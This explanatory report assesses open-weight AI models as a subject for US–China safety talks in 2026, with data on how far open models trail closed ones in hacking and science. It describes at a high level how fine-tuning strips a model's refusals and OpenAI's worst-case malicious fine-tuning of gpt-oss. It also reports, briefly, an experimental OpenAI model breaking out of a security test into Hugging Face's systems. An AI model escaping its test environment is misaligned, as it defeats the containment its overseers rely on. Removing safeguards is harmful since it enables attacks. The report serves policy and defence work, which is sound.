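# Open-weight AI models as an area for US–China cooperation in 2026

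## Open-weight models and the June 2026 proposal

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service. Companies in the United States and China both publish open-weight models, and criminals can download them as easily as researchers can. On 14 June 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper published *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* in The Wire China, a news magazine about China's economy. They argued that the two governments, which had just agreed to start talking about AI, should discuss open-weight models, and that the subject is unusually well suited to talks between rivals.

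Most open-weight models are not open source, although journalists and officials often call them that. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out, their developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and the training process. The missing parts matter little for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run a model. The framework is a Chinese document, written jointly by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI.

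### Downloading a model and using one through an API

Most software that uses a closed model does so through an application programming interface (API), which sends the user's text to the provider's computers, where the model runs, and returns the answer. Because every request passes through its machines, the provider can ask customers who they are, filter inputs and outputs, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also replace the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version.

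*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and published a repaired one, but it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded. Developers also cannot see how people use those copies, because the model runs on the users' own or rented machines and sends no data back, and they cannot cut off a user by closing an account. Tse and colleagues note that a company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes but cannot make the model closed again afterwards.

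Much the same is true of safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping people cause harm. Some are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks requests about explosives, and a person who runs the model at home can leave the filter out. Others are part of the model, which has learned in training to refuse. People usually attack these by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best hope to make the work laborious. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards were already in circulation. Users also trick closed models into giving harmful answers with cleverly worded prompts, but the provider has a chance to notice and respond.

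The two kinds of access are less distinct in daily use than they sound. Large models need expensive hardware, and many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company or the developer for API access instead of downloading the weights. A host has the same powers over its customers as the provider of a closed model, but customers it turns away can go to another host or download the weights and run the model themselves. Withdrawing a hosted service still has some value because it makes the model harder to access, but it does not affect existing copies.

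The benefits also come from this loss of control. Scientists can study the internals of an open model, which they cannot do through an API. A hospital can run one on its own premises without sending patient data elsewhere, and developers can adapt one to a language that the large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that network defenders can use an open model to look for weaknesses in their systems without depending on a handful of closed providers.

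### The Beijing agreement of May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, where he and President Xi agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed this on 19 May but named no topics (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, farm goods and rare earths but does not mention AI. The fullest American account came from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said on television that the two countries would work out best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted by Semafor. A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a lone attacker. The two governments had held no formal talks on AI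 risks since May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* summarised a Wall Street Journal report from about a week before the summit, which said the two sides were considering regular talks on unexpected behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. The Journal's sources, unnamed people familiar with the discussions, said a dialogue could cover these topics, and Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* also described them as possibilities. Neither government confirmed the list when it announced the agreement, and in July Quartz (2026) reported that the topics of the talks were still not settled.

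In May, the specific link between the dialogue and open models rested on the Journal's sources. Bessent's concern about non-state actors is on the record, but he spoke of powerful models in general. Officials were then worried about Mythos, a closed model from the US company Anthropic that had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. The Reuters report of his remarks, which TechCentral carried, describes officials' alarm that criminals or terrorists might exploit Mythos to disrupt the financial system, and does not mention open weights.

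### The argument of Loke and Casper

Loke studies China's AI policy as a research fellow at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Casper is a computer scientist who works largely on safeguards for open models and was about to join the Harvard Kennedy School. In their opinion article, Loke and Casper acknowledge that the three reported topics lack official confirmation, then argue for the one about open models. Their argument can be set out as six premises.

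1. **Harm from open models crosses borders.** Open-weight models spread through channels that no one controls and often no one can monitor. A user needs only a computer, or rented hardware. Blocking a platform does little: China bans Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing open models, and yet Chinese companies made 41 percent of the models that people download from it.

2. **Anyone can inspect published weights, so the two sides need little trust.** Researchers in any country can download an open model, test it and check whether it meets a standard. With a closed model, a foreign government has to take the developer's word or negotiate some special form of access.

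3. **Both governments want open models to thrive.** The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorses them as a source of innovation. China has long given them a central place in its industrial strategy, and more so since early 2025, when the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek persuaded officials and investors that the country could keep up despite a shortage of computing power. Loke and Casper add that open models create value wherever people use them, which makes it harder to treat their progress as one nation's gain and another's loss.

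4. **Both sides already test open models.** In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank with government ties evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models, has examined open models including DeepSeek's, with American models as the yardstick.

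5. **A serious incident would bring a backlash in both countries.** If a powerful open model played a part in a disaster, the public would turn on open models and the benefits of the third premise would be at risk. Neither government, they write, needs a "Chernobyl Moment" for open-weight AI.

6. **The time for shaping norms is short.** As open models spread and grow more capable, rules that each country has made by itself will become harder to align and revise.

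All six depend on Loke and Casper's assumption that open models trail the closed frontier (the highest level of capability that any model has reached) by only a few months, and that people with modest budgets and varying skill can improve an open model and use it for biological or cyber attacks. If so, abilities like those of Mythos will soon be available for download. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of high-risk frontier models before release, which Loke and Casper read as a sign that the US government expects such abilities to spread.

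The June 2026 proposal starts modestly, with a technical working group that would not require a treaty. The two governments would appoint policy and technical experts, who would take advice from the leading developers in each country and meet regularly to exchange concerns and good practice. If the group did well, its work could feed into shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and give the two sides a place to clear up misunderstandings. The two sides might later agree on red lines, meaning capabilities or levels of risk that neither would accept, for both open and closed models. Including closed models goes beyond what the proposal's premises support, because a foreign government cannot download a closed model and test it. Red lines for those models would have to rest on trust built through the earlier work or on some other means of checking.

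The first step is close to what more cautious writers also favour. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts, and think the security of open models is a sensible subject for it. They disagree with Loke and Casper about what should follow. They think the talks should not be a negotiation, and that red lines could come up only after confidence has been built slowly. They also think Beijing would see any American pressure to restrict China's open models as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry in the name of safety.

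Loke and Casper see that danger too, and they attach two caveats to their case. One is that open models, which both governments are supposed to want, are also a tool in their contest over chips. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they soften the effect of those controls. American officials worry about losing control of the technology on which open models run, and about how a Chinese lead in open models would affect the US policy of staying ahead through export controls.

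The other caveat is that, with trust this low, either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. A government could write a test that its rival's models were likely to fail, then cite the failures to keep those models out of other countries' markets. Some Chinese scholars have a similar fear. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in AI Safety in China, warned during the summit that security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI, including open-source models, and said that China would not let itself be drawn into a compliance system that the United States alone had defined. Loke and Casper offer no mechanism to prevent this. They say that both sides must act in good faith and keep to shared interests, so good faith is close to being a seventh premise.

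### Facts, judgements and what each premise requires

Anyone can check the factual claims that open models circulate across borders, that outsiders can test them and that government bodies in both countries do so. The claim that both governments want open models to thrive rests partly on judgement. The policy documents exist, but readers have to infer from them what each government wants and how much it would give up for it. The backlash and the closing window are forecasts of how publics and officials will behave. Evidence can make these forecasts more or less plausible, but nobody can confirm or rule them out until events unfold.

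The Hugging Face figure shows where models come from, but a Chinese model does no harm merely by running on an American laptop. The cross-border premise holds only if a downloaded model gives an attacker something that search engines, ordinary hacking tools and older models do not, and if neither country can keep the danger out with its own laws and network blocks. A month after Loke and Casper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) took the same view, with Chinese and American scientists among its more than 100 contributors. It calls managing open-weight misuse "a shared international interest", because released weights spread internationally and irreversibly and their safeguards are fairly easy to remove. The Consensus is not independent support, since Casper was one of its lead writers and Loke a contributor.

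The premise about inspection matters most, because two governments that both want to remove a shared danger may still do nothing if neither can check what the other does. Inspection can replace trust only if testing the published weights reveals what a determined attacker could get the model to do, and such an attacker would fine-tune it first. Testing the model as released is therefore not enough, and Casper and colleagues treat testing under deliberate tampering as an area with open technical problems. Moreover, outsiders can examine the weights only after publication, when nobody can recall them. Inspection can show whether a developer kept to an agreed standard, and perhaps deter the next breach, but it cannot prevent the release of a model that falls short. Preventing that would require the developer to share the weights or test results before release, and the other side would then have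 to trust what it received.

Both sides already test models, but this helps the argument only if they test for the same risks. A regulator that tests for flaws in the code a model writes and an agency that tests for help with pathogens may both call their concern "security" but have little to compare. Each government would also have to be willing to show the other its methods and results.

The policy papers support a narrower claim about incentives than the argument for cooperation needs. Washington may well want American open models to succeed and Chinese ones to fail, and Beijing may want the reverse. Cooperation requires each government to value an open ecosystem that includes its rival's models, or at least to prefer both countries publishing open models to neither doing so. That preference must also last. Supporting open models is easy while they trail the best closed models, but the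 argument concerns what happens as they catch up.

The backlash premise requires the public to blame open models as a class. Investigators would first have to establish that an open model was involved, which is difficult because, as Tse and colleagues note, developers cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source. Even then, if an extortion gang used a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals and voters blamed China, the US government would have a reason to ban Chinese models but little reason to cooperate. For the prospect of a backlash to motivate cooperation now, officials in both capitals must also expect one and be willing to act before it comes.

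The argument that the window is short assumes that neither country has yet fixed its rules for open models, and that those rules will be hard to change once agencies and companies have adapted to them. This is a reasonable guess about bureaucracies. The technology provides a stronger reason for haste. A standard agreed in 2028 could govern models released after it, but not weights that people had downloaded in 2026 and 2027. This makes the matter urgent only if the models released in the meantime are dangerous enough to regret releasing.

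## The leading Chinese open models and their distance from the frontier

Loke and Casper's proposal depends on open models trailing the best closed ones by only a few months. The open models nearest the frontier are Chinese. Those that appear most often in test results come from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen).

### The Chinese models and the hardware they need

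Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, setting off a dispute in Washington over Chinese open models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (essentially its weights), which made it the largest open-weight model in the world at the time, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It uses only some of its weights for each piece of text it processes. Before Moonshot published the weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that it used about 50 billion, but the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion.

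This design saves computation but not memory, because the computer still has to hold all 2.8 trillion numbers. Moonshot stores them in a four-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, with almost none left for running the model. Few people own such a machine, but the software developer Simon Willison noticed that seven providers were already selling access to K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out.

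Under the K3 licence, quoted in Willison (2026), a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it sells access to models as a service and, with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. This protects Moonshot's business against large hosts but does not prevent criminals from using the model.

| Developer | Open-weight models of 2026 | Size and hardware |
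|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (27 July); Kimi K3.1 Pro (by 21 November) | K3: 2.8 trillion parameters; more than ten H200 chips |
| DeepSeek | V4 (preview 24 April, full release of V4-Pro 13 August); V4.1-Flash (10 September, updated 17 October) | V4.1-Flash: 552 billion parameters; at least two H200 chips if compressed to four bits per weight |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (16 June); GLM-5.3 (by 10 September) | GLM-5.2: a server with several data-centre chips |
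| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B (August) | 27 billion parameters; about 14 gigabytes at four bits, within reach of a good gaming computer |

The DeepSeek dates come from the release log that DeepSeek (2025) keeps up to date in its software documentation, and the size of V4.1-Flash comes from China Economic Review (*DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026). Tencent also published the weights of its flagship model, on 20 November (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026). Around the same time, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).

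Some Chinese companies have kept their best models closed. In 2025 Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max, then its strongest model, without publishing the weights, and ByteDance did the same with the models behind its Doubao chatbot. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed a version of Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to publish it soon, but the 27-billion-parameter version was the one that became popular on Hugging Face. DeepSeek may become more selective too. In early December it set conditions for future releases that would have it withhold some weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

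### The American open models

The strongest American models are closed, and the open ones have mostly been much smaller than the Chinese ones. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, compares the largest open model that each country released in each month from January to July 2026. The largest Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of the seven months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (561 billion) and Inkling (952 billion), from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

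OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip. Google's Gemma models are not among the main original American models above 100 billion parameters. Most American releases above that size were Chinese models that an American company had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to its own chips.

American companies released more open models in the autumn. Meta published Muse-Glimmer-30B under the Apache licence, which allows almost any use, and it had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's autumn report by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had reached 2.44 million. But Muse-Glimmer's 30 billion parameters make it about a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3, and most of the contenders for the strongest open model are still Chinese.

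### What the adoption figures count

The 41 percent share of downloads that Loke and Casper cited in June comes from a March report by Hugging Face (2026) and covers the preceding year. Downloads are an imperfect measure of users because they count a company repeatedly if its software fetches the same model for every automated test, and they leave out people who use Chinese models through an API.

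Most downloads are also of small models. In the summer report, models with fewer than a billion parameters made up 83 percent of all downloads to date of models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion made up 1 percent. The 41 percent figure is therefore good evidence that developers around the world build on Chinese models, but poor evidence of how many people have a copy of one near the frontier. That number may not matter much for misuse, since a group that wants to do harm needs only one copy.

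Another measure is the number of Qwen derivatives, which are models that other people have made from Qwen. A derivative can be a serious medical adaptation or a compressed copy that nobody has used. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March, or more than 200,000 including every model whose maker had tagged it as related to Qwen. By the end of July the narrower count was 151,448, according to the summer report as quoted by Constellation Research, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. By the autumn it had passed 170,000, which fits the summer report's rate of about 200 a day.

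Chinese official figures are larger and harder to interpret. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (人民日报 [People's Daily], 2026) cites the industry ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, but doesn't explain what the ministry counts as a download. The article also reports that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November, and that they had led there for 29 weeks running. Token counts are closer to actual use than download counts, but OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around on price, so Chinese models probably do better there than in the market as a whole.

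### How evaluators measure the lag

To work out how far behind an open model is, evaluators give it the same tests as a series of older closed models. They find the closed model with the most similar results and count the months between the two release dates. The choice of tests can change the estimated gap a good deal.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, is a clear example. CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models with a method borrowed from school examinations, in which every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

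$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting all the results together, then puts ability on a scale where 400 more points means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

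On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model matched closed models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. Still, CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China's, and its eight-month figure is an average across subjects in which the model's standing varied widely.

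### The UK estimate for hacking

The most careful estimate of the gap between open and closed models is for hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, published its first public measurement of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025.

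AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older, although Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places it between Opus 4.5 and the earlier GPT-5.

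AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack by themselves on simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

The range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on "The Last Ones". It fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders. Only eight of the 70 short tasks are at expert level, which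 leaves little evidence for telling the strongest models apart.

AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than they looked. They were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker using a cheaper model can afford more attempts, which may make up for some of the difference in skill.

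A lag in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability unless we know how fast the frontier is moving. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. If the frontier speeds up, the same lag would mean a bigger gap in ability.

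### Later estimates and other subjects

Most of the later general estimates are at the low end of AISI's range or below it. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks AI models can complete to calculate a lag of about 4.4 months, and cites an average of four months from the research group Epoch AI. Hugging Face's autumn report gives a lag of two to five months, based on a ranking that combines several tests. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved 69 percent of the tasks, compared with 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74 percent for the leading model.

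The open models are much further behind in science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which the autumn report also covers, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 13 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, while most of the open models scored below 10 percent. The low scores are somewhat reassuring about the risk of biological weapons, but a test of general scientific work is only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

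Some older estimates, which found a longer gap, compare Chinese models with American ones instead of open models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The two comparisons give similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The results would differ more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

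The evidence supports Loke and Casper's "few months" estimate for coding and many short hacking tasks, but supports it less well for science and for long attacks that a model has to carry out alone.

### When open models should match Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the usual reference point for dangerous hacking skill. AISI found that in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability since its testing began. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

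Adding four to seven months to April gives a window from August to November 2026. In June, before AISI published its figures, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, gave a similar estimate, saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

Kimi K3 came out a few weeks before the window opened and was better at hacking than any earlier open model. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 cases, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

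K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was only the second model to finish one of these end-to-end simulations when AISI tested it in the spring, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of the security firm's long attack scenarios. Closed models first did so early in 2026, and K3 had followed by the summer. Open models seem to reach a first success within months of closed models, but take longer to succeed reliably.

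These results rule out a lag of two or three months for Mythos-like skills. They are consistent with a lag of four to seven months, and equally with the eight months that CAISI measured for V4 Pro across all subjects. An eight-month lag would move the date to December. There is little public evidence of how the models released inside the window perform, which is what matters now. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash, its September model, beat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, another hacking test, but this is the company's own result and the comparison is with other Chinese models. Neither AISI nor CAISI is known to have published a cyber test of V4.1-Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

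The window closed at the end of November with no public result showing whether an open model had caught up with Mythos. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. It measured the lag over a period of steadier progress, and an unusually large advance may take longer to copy.

### Why first place on a leaderboard is not parity

A week before the two institutes published their test of K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website or app that people see. K3 did beat both in the ranking Axios cited, which came from Arena, a company that shows people the work of two models and asks which they prefer. But voters judge how well a page looks and works, which has little to do with whether a model can sustain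 a 32-step network attack. On the broader index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 was third, behind the same two American models.

Similar scores can also be misleading if the test has become too easy. On one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 98 percent and Mythos Preview at 95 percent, which left little room to measure a difference between them. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

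## How non-state actors could misuse downloaded models

A group that wants to attack someone with an open-weight model has to get the weights, find a computer that can run them, get past the model's refusals and use the model. It then has to do whatever else the attack requires in the real world. The developer loses almost all its influence once the group has the weights, but others can still intervene.

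| Step | What the attacker needs | Who can still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | An internet connection | The developer, until it publishes; the download site, until others copy the files |
| Finding computing power | A suitable computer, or money to rent one | Cloud providers and hosting companies |
| Adapting the model | Some skill, or a version someone else has altered | The developer, through safeguards built in earlier; a cloud provider that checks its customers |
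| Using the model | Software that lets the model act | A hosting company; nobody, if the model runs privately |
| Completing the attack | A vulnerable network, or materials and a laboratory | Network defenders, suppliers, laboratories and police |

### From the download to the attack

A download site can take a model down or make users register, but these measures stop working once someone has copied the files elsewhere. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that "stripped" models, altered so they no longer refuse requests, circulate on the same sites as the originals. Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks how terrorists use technology.

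A small model can run unseen on a gaming computer, but a large one usually requires rented hardware, and the company renting it out knows who is paying. A cloud provider that rents out bare machines may never look at what runs on them, whereas a host that sells API access can watch for abuse. Hadley wants hosts to check on customers who run models at scale with the safeguards removed.

Many criminals already depend on legitimate companies for AI. The security firm ThreatDown (2026) mapped websites that sell AI services to criminals and found resellers, repackaged mainstream models and frauds. The sites' unwitting suppliers included Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenRouter. Models that criminals had trained from scratch were extremely rare.

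An attacker may not have to adapt a model, because other people have often already published adapted versions. ThreatDown counted more than 22 million downloads in 30 days of models with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". This figure does not measure crime, because the models also have lawful uses and download counts overstate the number of users.

Removing refusals gets harder as models grow, and it can make a model less capable. But Hadley reports that people have removed refusals from large open models within days of release, and that researchers have also removed them from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. When Moonshot published K3 in July, nobody outside the company knew how well its safeguards would hold up. This may hardly matter for hacking, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and network attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, and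 DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally in AISI's tests.

To do more than answer questions, a model needs a harness, which is software that lets it run programs and keeps it working towards a goal. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist interviewed for Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, thinks much of the danger lies in the harness. Criminals can find basic harnesses online. If they run the model and harness on their own machines, no provider can cut them off, and their targets are the next people with a chance to stop them.

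### Bottlenecks in cyber attacks

A model can do much of the work of a cyber attack itself, because the target is also a computer. The joint British and American test found that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone had already given it access. However, the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. On a real network, an attacker has to get in and avoid detection, and a criminal also has to make money from the break-in.

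Defenders are left with most of the work and have little time to do it. Between January and June, attackers adopted newly published exploits within 48 hours in 88 percent of cases, according to CrowdStrike findings reported by SiliconANGLE. A bank may be able to repair its systems in two days, but many hospitals and town governments cannot. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to guard every route. The paper also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would have the advantage in the short term. Police can seize servers and arrest people, but usually after the damage is done and often only with help from another country.

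Open models also help defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. A rule that kept hacking skills out of open models would have made that investigation harder.

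### Bottlenecks in biological weapons

A person still has to carry out any laboratory procedure that a model explains. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan worries that AI could help untrained people find materials, make an agent and disperse it. He considers dispersal an important bottleneck that AI might ease. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the US–China expert dialogue that the essay comes from, replies that biological design tools are most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online.

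If Qi is right, laboratories, their suppliers and customs officers can still stop an attacker even when the developer no longer can. Michael O'Hanlon, an American participant, favours screening people who seek advanced tools for making DNA. He also points out that biological laboratories are much harder to spot than nuclear plants, which makes any ban difficult to verify.

A biological attack takes longer than a cyber attack and gives outsiders more chances to notice. But a single failure to stop one could kill a great many people, and there is no equivalent of a next-day software patch. Society can learn from frequent small cyber attacks but may get no such warning before a serious biological one.

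### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They also trained it to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities.

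The biology training helped, partly because the altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but lower on the other three internal tests. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

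The hacking training had little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general incompetence, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which more hacking practice did not fix.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance the frontier. It probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers gave gpt-oss malicious training but did not give the rival open models the same training before comparing them.

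The reassuring half of these results is now out of date. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network once, less than a year after every model in OpenAI's test had failed. The tests used different simulated networks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but Kimi K3 stayed on task over a long attack, which gpt-oss could not do. The comparison with o3 is also dated, because DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matches o3's successor, GPT-5, in general ability. That does not prove that V4 Pro is better at dangerous biology, and open models' weakness in science is a reason to doubt it.

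There is no worst-case biology test of the 2026 models on the scale of OpenAI's. Hadley knew of no developer of a major open model that had published an attempt to strip that model's safeguards. He overlooked OpenAI's paper, but such publications are evidently rare.

### Safeguards that survive modification

A developer that expects people to tamper with its model can try to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, later co-wrote the proposal in The Wire China.

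The researchers listed terms that often appear in writing about biological threats and removed documents that contained at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

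The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text over 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models still did badly on questions about the removed material. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues still reported that the best methods for making a finished model forget could withstand no more than that.

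This is the most encouraging result in the field, but it has clear limits:

- **The attack was cheap.** It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The experiment does not show what a richer attacker could do with more text and more time.
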